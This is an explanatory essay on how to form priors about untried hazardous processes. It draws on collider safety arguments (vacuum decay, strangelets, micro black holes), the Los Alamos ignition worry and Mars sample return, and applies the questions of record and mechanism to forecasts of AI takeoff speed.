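# Priors for hazardous processes that have never been run: natural exposure, analogy, mechanism and the speed of AI takeoff

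## What supports a prior about a process that has never been run?

People sometimes have to judge how dangerous a process is before anyone has run it. Physicists did so before the first nuclear explosion and again before switching on new particle colliders. Researchers and governments now do so for artificial intelligence (AI) that could take over much of the work of improving AI. Running the process would be the most direct test, but that is no use if the worry is that it cannot be stopped. Confidence that the process is safe, or that it is dangerous, then has to rest on a record of similar events, an understanding of how the process works, or an analogy with something better known.

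In the 1940s, some physicists at Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere or the oceans in an unstoppable chain reaction. They had no earlier explosions to learn from, so Konopinski and colleagues worked through the physics and concluded that it was unreasonable to expect nitrogen fusion to spread through the air. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent (2003) considers this a fairly definitive refutation, but notes that the group left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way.

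Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the bomb project, reportedly said later that he would have stopped the tests had the chance of catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physical argument against a catastrophe was strong, but it gave no probability. Kent found nothing in the analysis from which anyone could have derived Compton's figure, and no one has found another argument for it. Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem at Los Alamos, thought the figure far too large and suggested, when Kent consulted him through an intermediary in 2000, that Compton had made it up.

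### Six terms

A *prior* is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence that bears directly on it. For example, a physicist might have thought, before the first atomic bomb test, that the bomb had a one-in-a-billion chance of igniting the atmosphere.

A *base rate* is how often an outcome has occurred in a set of past cases, called the *reference class*. *Facts, Values and Quanta*, a paper on quantum physics, uses the geological record to put the chance that a ten-kilometre asteroid will hit the Earth in the next 50 years at about one in a million, which amounts to about one such impact every 50 million years. The reference class here is impacts by bodies of roughly that size. Counting every meteorite instead would give a far higher rate that was useless for judging the danger of a large one.

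*Mechanism* means the causal steps by which a process produces its outcome, known well enough to predict what happens when conditions change. For example, astronomers can use the law of gravitation to calculate the path of a newly discovered asteroid.

A *risk bound* is an upper limit that the evidence puts on a probability. Dar and colleagues argued from astronomical observations that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven had a less than 2 in 100 million chance of destroying the Earth over ten years of running. A *risk estimate* gives the probability itself. Compton's figure of three in a million was, as Kent points out, an estimate, though an unjustifiable one.

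The figure of 2 in 100 million is an upper bound on the collider's risk, though readers easily mistake it for an estimate. Kent explains that such a bound comes from astronomers not seeing something they should have seen if the risk were above a certain value. That absence is compatible with any smaller risk, including zero, and Kent adds that the true risk was exactly zero if current physical theory is correct.

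When a decision has to rest on the bound alone, though, Kent recommends assuming that the probability equals the bound and asking whether we would still go ahead. The Brookhaven bound, multiplied by the six billion people then alive, gives 120 expected deaths, and Kent doubts that any government would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people. An experiment whose bound fails this test may still be safe, but the case for running it needs another argument as well.

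Every calculated probability of disaster is also conditional on the argument behind it being sound, as Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) observe in *Probing the Improbable*. The theory, the model or the arithmetic could be wrong. If a calculation puts the risk at one in a billion, but one in a thousand such calculations is seriously flawed, the flawed cases contribute more to the total risk than the calculated figure does whenever the chance of disaster in those cases exceeds one in a million. The calculation itself doesn't help estimate that chance.

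### How probable, and how settled

Two outcomes can be equally probable even though new evidence would change one probability much more than the other. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 500 of 1,000 tosses, and another, which may be bent, has never been tossed. A rule that goes back to Laplace estimates the chance of heads on the next toss as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2), assuming that every degree of bias was equally likely before any tosses. It gives 50 per cent for both coins. If each coin then lands heads ten times in a row, the estimate rises to 50.5 per cent for the tested coin and about 92 per cent for the untested one.

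How much new evidence should change a probability depends on the kind of evidence as well as the amount. Another year without an impact by a ten-kilometre body should barely change the one-in-a-million figure, but a telescope sighting of one on course for the Earth should overturn it within days.

Bayes' rule gives the size of the move. In its simplest form,

odds after the evidence = odds before × (chance of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of the evidence if it is false).

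Someone who gives a claim a 20 per cent chance holds odds of 1 to 4. Evidence three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false raises the odds to 3 to 4, or about 43 per cent. Evidence equally likely in both cases leaves the probability at 20 per cent, however much of it there is. So a probability can stay the same for years either because it already reflects a great deal of relevant evidence or because no relevant evidence has come in, and its stability alone doesn't show which.

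Forecasts of human-level AI have been unstable. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review that language models mostly drafted under human direction, compare two surveys of AI researchers. In 2022 the median respondent expected a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2060. A year later the median date was 2047. That shift may have been a sensible reaction to new systems. But when the question in the later survey was about the "full automation of labor", the median was 2116, and the need for businesses to adopt the machines can hardly explain all of the 69-year gap. Nobody can yet check how accurate these forecasts are, because the event has not happened.

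This distinction affects whether to study a process before starting it. There is a good case for doing so if a modest amount of study could change the probability a lot, but little benefit in waiting if the probability would barely change.

### Record and mechanism

A relevant record and an understood mechanism can each be present without the other, which gives four combinations.

| | Mechanism understood | Mechanism not understood |
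|---|---|---|
| **Relevant record** | *Asteroid impact.* Geologists can estimate how often large bodies have hit the Earth, and astronomers can calculate whether a particular one will. | *A long-used drug that works for unknown reasons.* Doctors know its usual harms from decades of patients, though nobody can explain its effect. |
| **No relevant record** | *The first nuclear reactor.* Nobody had run one before 1942, but its builders understood the chain reaction well enough to predict its behaviour. | *AI takeoff.* Nobody has watched AI go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and researchers understand only in part how that would happen. |

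The drug and the reactor have opposite weaknesses. Decades of prescriptions justify a good deal of confidence about the next patient if the dose is the usual one and the patient resembles earlier patients. Doubling the dose removes much of that confidence, because nobody can calculate the effect without knowing the mechanism. The reactor's builders could calculate the effects of untried changes, but their confidence depended on a theory that might have left something out, and they had no earlier reactors to check it against. With asteroids, scientists can check the past record and the theory against each other.

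Real cases do not always fit in one cell. The collider bounds, for example, depend on both the record and theory. They start from the fact that the Moon and the stars are still there, but Kent points out that deriving a bound from that fact requires theoretical assumptions about how the feared particles would form and behave, both in nature and in the collider. If the theory is wrong, the argument from theory and the argument from the record may fail together, so it would be a mistake to multiply two small probabilities as though the arguments were independent.

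An argument by analogy relies on a record of cases that resemble the new process only in some respects. How well it supports a prior depends on whether those respects drive the outcome, and judging that requires knowing at least some of the mechanism.

### Takeoff and its speed

*AI takeoff* is AI's progress from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and *takeoff speed* is how quickly that happens. Writers on the subject agree on little else, because they measure different intervals.

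The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) classifies takeoffs by clock time. According to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the relevant chapter, a takeoff is slow if machines take decades or centuries to get from human level to superintelligence, moderate if they take months or years, and fast if they take minutes to days. The classes differ in what people could do in the meantime, since legislatures can act within decades but can hardly meet within days.

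Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed in 2018 to define takeoff speed by economic growth. Under his definition, which Kokotajlo reproduces in a note for the research group AI Impacts, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. "Slow" is relative, since doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at 3 per cent a year output takes more than 23 years to double.

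The available historical record depends on the choice of measure. Bostrom's interval has no base rate because no machine has ever gone from human level to superintelligence. World output has a historical record, though a poor one. Kokotajlo searched estimates reaching far back into prehistory for any doubling of output that was not preceded by another doubling at most four times as long. He found two apparent instances, one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, around the beginnings of agriculture, where the records are sparse. These provide a rough base rate, but the output figures are not enough to determine whether the spread of farming belongs in the same reference class as AI.

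The measures can also give different results for the same course of events. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI might improve gradually and yet have no major effect on the economy until it is close to transforming it. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output, that part quadruples every year, and everything else grows by 3 per cent a year. Total output is up by about 38 per cent after four years, has more than doubled after five, and is more than five times its starting level after six. The first one-year doubling begins about halfway through the fifth year, before any four-year doubling is complete. This takeoff is therefore not slow by Christiano's definition, even though AI's own growth rate never changed.

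The opposite can happen too. Sarma and colleagues note that the two definitions would give different results if capabilities rose quickly inside laboratories before anyone deployed them, because growth figures would not reflect the rise at the time. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* argues more generally against using economic growth to measure takeoff speed.

Tom Davidson uses another interval in his 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the time from AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This interval ends at about the point where Bostrom's starts. Two people who each forecast three years, one for Davidson's interval and one for Bostrom's, are therefore forecasting different periods, and someone could consistently expect one to be long and the other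 short.

### Two levels of mechanism

For AI takeoff, "mechanism" covers two things. The first is how a trained model works internally. Engineers run a training procedure that adjusts an enormous number of numerical settings until the model performs well, rather than writing out the rules it follows. They then have to investigate how those settings turn a question into an answer. The second is the feedback loop in AI research, in which better AI speeds up the work that produces still better AI.

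*Superintelligence 6* illustrates the feedback with an ordinary company. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use. Google's staff spend perhaps 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching the web, so the improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time and the next improvement arrives very slightly sooner. This loop is too weak to notice. If Google's products did nearly all of its employees' work, a 10 per cent improvement across the board would make the company close to 10 per cent more productive, and later improvements would arrive noticeably sooner. Bostrom uses the term *crossover* for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

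Knowledge at one level does not supply knowledge at the other. A researcher who could trace every step inside a model might be able to explain why it writes correct programs and predict where it will make mistakes. She would still not know how long the necessary experiments take, or whether improvements in training methods get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and the speed of the loop depends on both. An economist could fit a curve to past research effort and progress without examining how the models work. He might forecast the speed fairly well and still have no idea how future systems would behave.

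The two kinds of ignorance therefore call for different evidence. Sarma and colleagues regard measurements of how much AI contributes to AI research as the most direct evidence available on the feedback loop. They caution that a rising share of automated research may be needed just to keep progress at its present pace, and that the most informative data belong to the companies that build the systems.

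## How can a natural record limit the risk of an artificial process?

A *natural exposure argument* infers that a process is safe because nature has long run the same process, or a harsher one, without disaster. Unlike most people judging an untried process, physicists assessing a new collider have such a natural record. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon, the stars and each other for billions of years, and some of these collisions are as violent as those the collider will produce. Physicists have worked out the argument most fully for colliders, where its strength varies greatly from one feared disaster to another.

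### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose each natural event has the same small chance p of causing a disaster, and N independent events have passed without one. The chance of such a record is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small. If pN equals 3, this is about 5 per cent. If p were above 3/N, the chance of at least one disaster would therefore have been more than 95 per cent, and in that sense the record puts p below 3/N with 95 per cent confidence.

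An experiment consisting of n similar events has a chance of disaster of at most n times p, so

risk of the experiment < 3n / N.

If a million natural events have caused no harm, for example, the chance of disaster per event is below 3 in a million, and an experiment that repeats the event 1,000 times carries a risk below 3 in 1,000. That limit is too high to be reassuring if the disaster would end the world. The argument becomes strong only when the natural events vastly outnumber the artificial ones.

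The 95 per cent figure describes how rarely a dangerous process would leave a clean record. Turning it into a probability that the process is safe requires a prior. Someone who started by treating every value of p between zero and one as equally likely would end up 95 per cent sure that p was below 3/N. A physicist with good theoretical reasons to think the disaster impossible would start with a much smaller estimate of p, and a clean record would barely change it.

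The calculation also assumes that each natural event was at least as likely to cause a disaster as each artificial one. If only one natural event in a million is comparable, N shrinks by a factor of a million and the ceiling on the risk rises by the same factor. Most of the dispute over colliders has been about how many natural collisions to count.

### Vacuum decay

In 1983, prompted by plans for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven, the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees considered the possibility that empty space is not in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a more stable one, and the change would spread outwards at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. They estimated how many cosmic-ray collisions had already occurred close enough and long enough ago for the effects to have reached us.

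Jaffe, Busza and colleagues updated the estimate in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, before the collider started up. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between heavy nuclei at comparable energies had occurred naturally, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned at RHIC over ten years. Dividing the planned number by the natural one, they concluded that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. This is n/N without the factor of 3, so it is a less demanding standard than 95 per cent confidence. If p were exactly 1/N, there would still be a 37 per cent chance of a clean record. The ceiling at 95 per cent confidence is 6 × 10⁻³⁶, and the difference has no practical importance.

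The choice of nuclei matters more, because the figure of 10⁴⁷ is for iron and RHIC collides gold. Nuclei as heavy as gold are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are about ten billion times rarer. This raises the ceiling to 2 × 10⁻²⁶. Nobody had directly measured how common such heavy nuclei are at these energies, so Jaffe and colleagues extrapolated from measurements at lower energies. They point out that their conclusion would hold even if this estimate were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

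The comparison works well here because the feared process is simple. A region of new vacuum would expand at the speed of light regardless of how fast the colliding nuclei were moving, and it would not first have to survive a journey through matter. Hut and Rees did not need to know whether our vacuum is unstable or what it might turn into. However, nobody could have survived such an event to record it, which affects how much our survival counts as evidence.

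### Strangelets

The other feared danger at RHIC was harder to compare with nature. In July 1999 the physicist Frank Wilczek, replying to a reader's letter in *Scientific American*, mentioned *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter that the collider might create. He compared them to "ice-9", a fictional substance that freezes an ocean on contact. Wilczek thought a disaster was not plausible, but questions about RHIC's safety multiplied in the media, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article on the legal challenge to colliders. Brookhaven's director commissioned a review from four physicists, including Wilczek.

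Protons and neutrons consist of two light kinds of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would also contain many of the heavier strange quarks. For one to be dangerous, four things would have to be true:

- Strange matter is stable in bulk.
- Small lumps of it last long enough to come to rest in ordinary matter.
- A collision between heavy nuclei can produce such a lump.
- The stable form has a negative electric charge.

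A positively charged strangelet would gather electrons and sit harmlessly in the surrounding material like an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a positively charged nucleus, then capture electrons until its charge was negative again and absorb another nucleus. In the worst case, this would continue until the Earth had become a ball of strange matter about 100 metres in radius.

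The Moon's survival seems to be good evidence against this, although cosmic ray collisions there differ from the ones at RHIC in a way that could matter a great deal. The Moon has no atmosphere to shield it, its surface is rich in iron, and cosmic rays have been hitting it for about five billion years without turning it into strange matter.

### Why speed matters

At RHIC, two beams of gold nuclei collide head-on with equal energies. Their momenta cancel, so anything that forms in the middle may be nearly at rest in the laboratory. On the Moon, a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, and whatever forms in the middle moves onward at close to the speed of light.

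Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* why this could spoil the comparison. A strangelet should be about as fragile as an ordinary nucleus, which has a fair chance of surviving a collision with another nucleus at less than a tenth of the speed of light. A slow strangelet leaving the RHIC detector would stop after passing through the equivalent of about one centimetre of water. A fast one on the Moon would need many collisions to stop, and would almost certainly break up first. RHIC could therefore create a dangerous strangelet that survived, even though all the similar ones created on the Moon had been too fast to survive.

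How much this weakens the lunar evidence depends on where in the collision strangelets form. Dar and colleagues assumed the worst case, in which strangelets form only in the middle and the Moon's survival gives no bound. Jaffe and colleagues saw no physical reason for this assumption. They expected strangelets to form mostly among the fragments of the original nuclei, and on the Moon the fragments of the struck nucleus move slowly enough for some strangelets to survive. They tried several versions of this pattern and divided the number of lunar collisions by a million, slightly more than their most pessimistic version required.

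They then calculated the bound in four ways, depending on which natural collisions they accepted as equivalent to RHIC's. The lower energy in the table is that of the AGS, an older Brookhaven accelerator, and "gold" includes all nuclei about as heavy as gold or heavier.

| Natural collisions counted | Number on the Moon in five billion years | Number after the reduction | Ceiling on the risk from ten years of RHIC |
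|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| "Gold" on iron, lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 (no limit) |

The number of collisions left in the bottom row equals the number planned at RHIC. Under those assumptions, the Moon has been through the equivalent of one run of the collider, and surviving one run is weak evidence that the next would be safe. Jaffe and colleagues put most weight on the top row because they considered iron a reasonable substitute for gold and expected strangelets to form more readily at lower energies.

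In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent (2000) played devil's advocate and pointed out that the lunar bounds could fail without any odd assumption about speed. If only collisions between two gold-like nuclei produce dangerous strangelets in significant numbers, none of the four figures applies, because the Moon's surface contains too little gold. This possibility reduces the number of natural collisions that count as evidence against a disaster at RHIC, but it doesn't make a disaster more likely.

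### Evidence from exploding stars

Dar and colleagues looked for natural collisions that would leave their products nearly at rest. This can happen when two cosmic rays of nearly equal energy meet almost head-on in interstellar space. Such collisions are rare, but a galaxy is large and old enough for many to have occurred.

Dar and colleagues' calculation begins with p, the chance that a single collision between gold nuclei at RHIC produces a slow strangelet. Over ten billion years, collisions between cosmic rays would leave about 10⁻⁴¹ × p strangelets in each cubic centimetre of a galaxy. A star like the Sun forms from the gas in about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres, so it would contain on average 10¹⁶ × p strangelets. Each contaminated star would turn into strange matter, releasing enough energy to look like a supernova, an exploding star. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per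 thousand years in a typical galaxy, and Dar and colleagues argued that someone would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again. p must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹, which puts the risk over RHIC's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions below 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

Strangelets might instead consume stars too slowly to cause an explosion. The converted stars would still give off energy, and together they would outshine the normal stars in their galaxy if there were too many. Under the most pessimistic assumptions about timing, the bound becomes 100 times weaker.

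This argument deals with the problem of speed but assumes that strangelets last for millions of years. A strangelet made in space has to survive until the gas around it collapses into a star, while one made at RHIC would need to last only about a ten-millionth of a second to come to rest in solid matter. If strangelets decayed after a second, for example, those made in space would disappear harmlessly, and supernova counts would not limit the risk from the collider. Kent also suggested that strangelets might form harmless products when they react with hydrogen, the main gas between the stars, but grow when they meet the heavier nuclei found on Earth.

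A short lifetime would not affect the lunar argument, since a strangelet created on the Moon's surface would immediately have matter around it. For both bounds to fail, strangelets would have to be short-lived and also have some property that made the lunar collisions irrelevant, such as forming only in the middle of a collision. Jaffe and colleagues called such assumptions bizarre or highly contrived, but conceded that anyone who made them would have no completely satisfactory bound based on observation alone.

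The lunar record also provides no evidence about hazards that would have left the Moon unharmed. Kent's example is a positively charged strangelet, which is harmless in rock but might start a runaway reaction in the centre of the Sun, where the pressure would overcome electrical repulsion. He thought the danger small, because someone would have to carry the strangelet to the Sun, but noted that reused detector parts are more likely than most objects to end up on a space probe.

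### How small a risk is small enough?

These calculations produced upper limits on the risk, which people quickly misread. Dar and colleagues concluded from their limit that RHIC could run safely for 500 million years. Kent replied that the limit allowed a high probability of destroying the Earth at some point during that time. If the risk were exactly at the limit, that probability would be 63 per cent.

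According to Kent, the first version of the Brookhaven review contained a similar mistake. The reviewers thought that a ceiling of 1 in 5,000 on the risk of destroying the Earth left a comfortable margin of error. After Kent criticised this, they improved their calculations by a factor of ten, removed the reassuring remarks and said they would not try to decide what limit was acceptable. Kent believed that the US government had authorised the experiments based on the first version, and he knew of no attempt to obtain approval again.

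Even the bound of 2 in 100 million allows 120 expected deaths. To find an acceptable limit, Kent looked at how regulators treat more ordinary dangers. Britain's National Radiological Protection Board required the operators of nuclear waste sites to keep the risk of certain accidents below one in a million per year. A typical such accident would kill perhaps five people, so the standard allowed five expected deaths per million years. Applying the same standard to an accident that would kill six billion people gives a limit of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Kent argued that this limit was, if anything, too generous, since people are usually more averse to one huge loss than to many small ones.

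The figure also leaves out everyone who would otherwise have been born. If Earth could support ten billion people at a time for the next billion years, each living a century, a catastrophe now would prevent about 10¹⁷ lives. Counting them lowers the limit to around 10⁻²² per year. Kent presented this as a crude calculation that people might reasonably reject.

Spread over ten years, the supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year, about two million times Kent's limit of 10⁻¹⁵. The best lunar bound is about 2,000 times that limit. The bound on vacuum decay, even for gold, is 2 × 10⁻²⁷ per year, which also satisfies the stricter limit. Kent's standard can therefore be met, but the evidence on strangelets did not meet it.

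Some physicists rejected the standard itself. Alvaro De Rújula, who led CERN's panel on the subject and helped derive the supernova bound, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Others thought an artificial risk acceptable if it was smaller than the risk of a giant asteroid impact. Kent put the risk of an impact that wiped out humanity at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁹ per year, but he objected that we do not normally let a company kill people merely because many more die of natural causes.

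A better objection is that Kent's limit ignores the experiment's benefits. Kent partly accepted this, but said that supporters of the experiment would then have to argue that the benefits justified the risk, whereas they had told the public that the risk was negligible. His test of 120 certain deaths also takes some account of benefits, since a government deciding whether to accept those deaths would weigh RHIC's scientific value.

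### The reply from theory

Jaffe and colleagues also answered that the case for safety did not depend on these bounds. They argued that existing theory was enough to exclude a disaster, because several independent and well-supported arguments would all have to be wrong at once. Strange matter is probably unstable, small lumps of it are even less stable, and the stable form would almost certainly have a positive charge.

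They thought the strongest point was that strangelets are hard to make. Strangelets are cold and dense, while collisions between heavy nuclei are extremely hot, and they repeated a comparison of making one this way to making an ice cube in a furnace. One model, which experimenters had fitted to data from the AGS, predicted one negatively charged strangelet of a representative size in about 10⁴⁶ collisions. The probability of making one over RHIC's lifetime would then be about 2 × 10⁻³⁵, even if every suitable cluster of particles turned into a strangelet. Nearly all the models they examined also predicted fewer strangelets at RHIC's energy than at the lower energies of machines that had already run.

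The other group of physicists, Dar and colleagues, was less confident in the theory. They agreed that it was very hard to see how a strangelet could form and survive at RHIC, but wrote that the theoretical tools then available could not settle the question. They therefore looked for an argument based on observation. Both groups thought RHIC was safe, but they disagreed about whether theory or observation gave the better reason to think so.

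Jaffe and colleagues were right that finding a gap in the lunar evidence does not increase the danger. But the gap leaves the case for safety resting on theory, and the figure of 2 × 10⁻³⁵ is reliable only if the model holds far outside the conditions in which anyone has tested it. They gave no probability that all the theoretical arguments were wrong at once. Kent left open whether the theory was convincing enough without the bounds.

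### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) raised the same problem of speed, and physicists answered it more completely. Some theories propose extra dimensions of space that would make gravity much stronger at very short distances. If they are right, the LHC might create microscopic black holes. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, examined whether such a black hole could settle inside the Earth and consume it.

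Giddings and Mangano first gave reasons to expect any such black hole to decay almost at once. Stephen Hawking calculated that black holes give off particles and lose mass, and one small enough for the LHC to create should vanish in roughly 10⁻²⁷ seconds. Quantum physics also gives a reason to expect decay that does not rely on his calculation. A heavy object decays into lighter ones unless a conserved quantity, such as electric charge, prevents it, and a black hole made from ordinary particles would have no conserved quantity that ordinary particles could not carry away. But nobody had observed the radiation Hawking predicted, so Giddings and Mangano also considered the case in which the black holes were stable.

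In that case electric charge matters. The LHC would usually make black holes by colliding quarks, which are charged, so many of the black holes would start out charged too. Cosmic rays would make similar ones, moving very fast. A charged object loses energy steadily as it passes through matter, and the Sun could stop charged black holes far heavier than any the LHC could create. Many would have come to rest in the Sun over billions of years without destroying it.

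This test does not cover a neutral black hole, which would pass through the Earth with only about one collision and through the Sun without stopping. The remaining danger was a black hole that lost its charge but did not decay. Losing charge and decaying depend on similar quantum principles, and Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which a black hole would do the first without the second. They tested the possibility anyway by looking at much denser objects.

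A white dwarf, the remnant of a star, has about the mass of the Sun in a volume the size of the Earth, and a heavy one can stop even neutral black holes. The number of black holes that cosmic rays would create there depends on the rays' composition, because a heavy nucleus divides its energy among many particles. Giddings and Mangano calculated that a white dwarf at least about as heavy as the Sun, with a radius of 5,400 kilometres, would have captured more than 5,000 black holes in ten million years even if all the cosmic rays were iron nuclei, the least favourable case. They counted only stars with weak magnetic fields, because incoming cosmic rays lose energy in a strong field.

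They then compared how quickly a black hole would grow inside the Earth and inside a white dwarf, assuming the fastest plausible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the star. The result depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger short-range form to the ordinary one. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would grow so slowly that the Sun would die first. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would have destroyed white dwarfs that astronomers can still see, some of them more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at any distance that would put the Earth in danger, black holes would already have destroyed these white dwarfs.

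Neutron stars, which are denser still, provide further evidence. Their magnetic fields block most of the cosmic rays that could create black holes, but some neutron stars have a companion star nearby. Cosmic rays hitting the companion would create neutral black holes, and some of these would fly into the neutron star unaffected by its field. A black hole that reached the centre would destroy the star within about ten million years, yet such pairs last for a billion years. This evidence is less secure than the evidence from white dwarfs because it depends more on the make-up of cosmic rays, which might be mostly heavy nuclei at the highest energies.

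### Higher energies

As collider energy increases, there are fewer comparable natural collisions to count, because high-energy cosmic rays are much rarer than low-energy ones. Dar and colleagues had already met this problem when they considered collisions between lead nuclei at the LHC, with beams about 30 times as energetic as RHIC's. Counting only natural collisions of at least that energy reduced their safety margin by a factor of about 53,000, which raises a ceiling on the risk of 2 in 100 million over ten years to roughly 1 in 1,000. They recommended looking for a better argument. One option was to also count collisions between iron nuclei, which would lower the ceiling by about 11 orders of magnitude if iron is as effective as lead at producing strangelets.

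Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, repeated the analysis of black holes for a proposed 100 TeV collider, which would have about seven times the energy of the LHC. (A TeV is a trillion electronvolts, and physicists use it to measure both energy and mass.) They concentrated on theories with six dimensions, because with seven or more dimensions a black hole would take longer than the lifetime of the Solar System to consume the Earth, and with five the danger would require very finely tuned assumptions.

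They concluded that the new collider could not create stable charged black holes, since white dwarfs would stop any that cosmic rays made. Stable neutral ones were harder to rule out. The heavier black holes that matter at this energy come from rarer cosmic rays, and these black holes move so fast that even a white dwarf may fail to stop them. The outcome depends on the *Planck mass*, which sets the energy at which gravity becomes strong. White dwarfs rule out stable neutral black holes if the Planck mass is below 7.3 TeV. Above about 14 TeV, the collider could not create black holes at all. Between these values, it might create some, but a white dwarf would be unlikely to have captured any.

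At the 7.3 TeV cut-off, Sokolov and Pshirkov expected a white dwarf to stop just one black hole in a billion years. With an expected number of one, a star has a 37 per cent chance of stopping none, so the survival of a single star is weak evidence. For three similar stars, the chance that none stops a black hole is 5 per cent, so the survival of all three would meet the same standard as the 3/N bound.

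The gap is only in the astronomical evidence, and Sokolov and Pshirkov describe it as "some loophole" that better data on cosmic rays or old neutron stars near the centre of the galaxy could close. They point out that even if the smallest black holes were stable, one that began to grow would soon be large enough for Hawking's calculation to apply, and would evaporate faster than it could take in matter. White dwarfs provided a check on this kind of reasoning for the LHC, but there would be no such check for part of the range at 100 TeV.

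### How much physics the argument needs

Kent argued that a bound deserves no more confidence than the physical assumptions behind it. Someone who infers from the Moon's survival that a risk is below 2 in 100 billion needs roughly that level of confidence that iron behaves like gold, and in their assumptions about how strangelets form and break up. Scientists would normally be satisfied with 99 per cent confidence in such an assumption, but here the remaining 1 per cent chance of error is far larger than the bound.

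The arguments about the three hazards require different amounts of physics. The vacuum-decay argument needed little more than the number of collisions and the fact that the change would spread at the speed of light. The black-hole argument required much more calculation, but most of it concerned gravity and ordinary matter at distances where physicists understand both well. Giddings and Mangano could treat the black hole as something that attracts and absorbs matter, without knowing what happens inside.

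A natural exposure argument therefore requires enough physics to show that the natural events were at least as dangerous as the artificial ones, but not a full theory of the hazard or even knowledge of whether it exists. For strangelets, that meant knowing which nuclei produce them, how fast they emerge and how long they last, which were among the things physicists understood least.

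## When does a natural record fail to carry over?

Physicists could use cosmic rays as evidence about colliders only after working out how closely the natural collisions resembled the artificial ones. For hazards outside physics, the resemblance is usually looser and harder to measure. The *transfer conditions* are the respects in which past cases must match a new process before their record tells us anything about it:

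- The same kind of event starts the process in nature and in the artificial case.
- Nature has delivered an equal or larger dose.
- Whatever arrives is in the same state, for example equally slow, equally intact or equally alive.
- The target in nature was at least as vulnerable.
- A disaster would have left signs that someone could have noticed.

The lunar evidence on strangelets was an imperfect match in dose, because the Moon's surface contains so little gold, and in state, because strangelets created there might have moved too fast to survive. Dose and state are harder to compare in biology, because microbes can multiply after they arrive and their state includes whether they are alive.

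### The argument from Martian meteorites

Space agencies want to bring rock and soil from Mars to Earth, partly to look for signs of life. Any living microbes in the samples might cause disease or disrupt ecosystems if they escaped. But rock from Mars already reaches Earth naturally. When a large asteroid or comet hits Mars, some debris escapes the planet's gravity, and a little of it eventually falls to Earth.

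*Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Mars Sample Return Missions* (2009), a report by a US National Research Council committee, estimates how often Martian meteorites land on Earth. Between 1815 and 1960, people in densely populated parts of Japan, India, Europe and North America saw 210 meteorites fall, and three came from Mars. The committee rounded this to one in 100. About 500 meteorites larger than half a kilogram fall on Earth each year, so perhaps five are Martian.

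Many scientists infer that any life on Mars has already reached Earth and done no harm. Robert Zubrin, founder of the Mars Society, has made this argument (Spaceflight Now, *Report recommends quarantine of Mars samples*). David Paige, a scientist on NASA's Perseverance rover team, told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that he thought the risks were not very high given "the history of contamination of Earth by Mars" (*Black swans from Mars?*, 2023). Dirk Schulze-Makuch of the Technical University Berlin made the same point to SpaceRef about samples that China plans to collect.

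According to David's *Wait a Minute!*, NASA planned to bring back about a pound of material. Five half-kilogram meteorites arrive every year, and together they weigh more than five times as much. But the danger depends on how many living organisms arrive, and nobody knows whether that number is large, small or zero.

### Why the National Research Council rejected it

The 2009 committee concluded that the meteorites were no reason to treat returned samples as harmless. It thought microbes could plausibly survive the trip from Mars, though it considered the journey between the planets the greatest danger to them. Some Martian meteorites show little damage from being blasted off the planet, and passing through Earth's atmosphere heats only their outer few millimetres.

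Measurements of cosmic-ray exposure show that the Martian meteorites in collections spent between 350,000 and 16 million years in space. A returned sample would spend less than a year there, inside a protective container. The committee therefore judged that living organisms in the sample would pose a significantly greater potential hazard than the same organisms arriving by meteorite.

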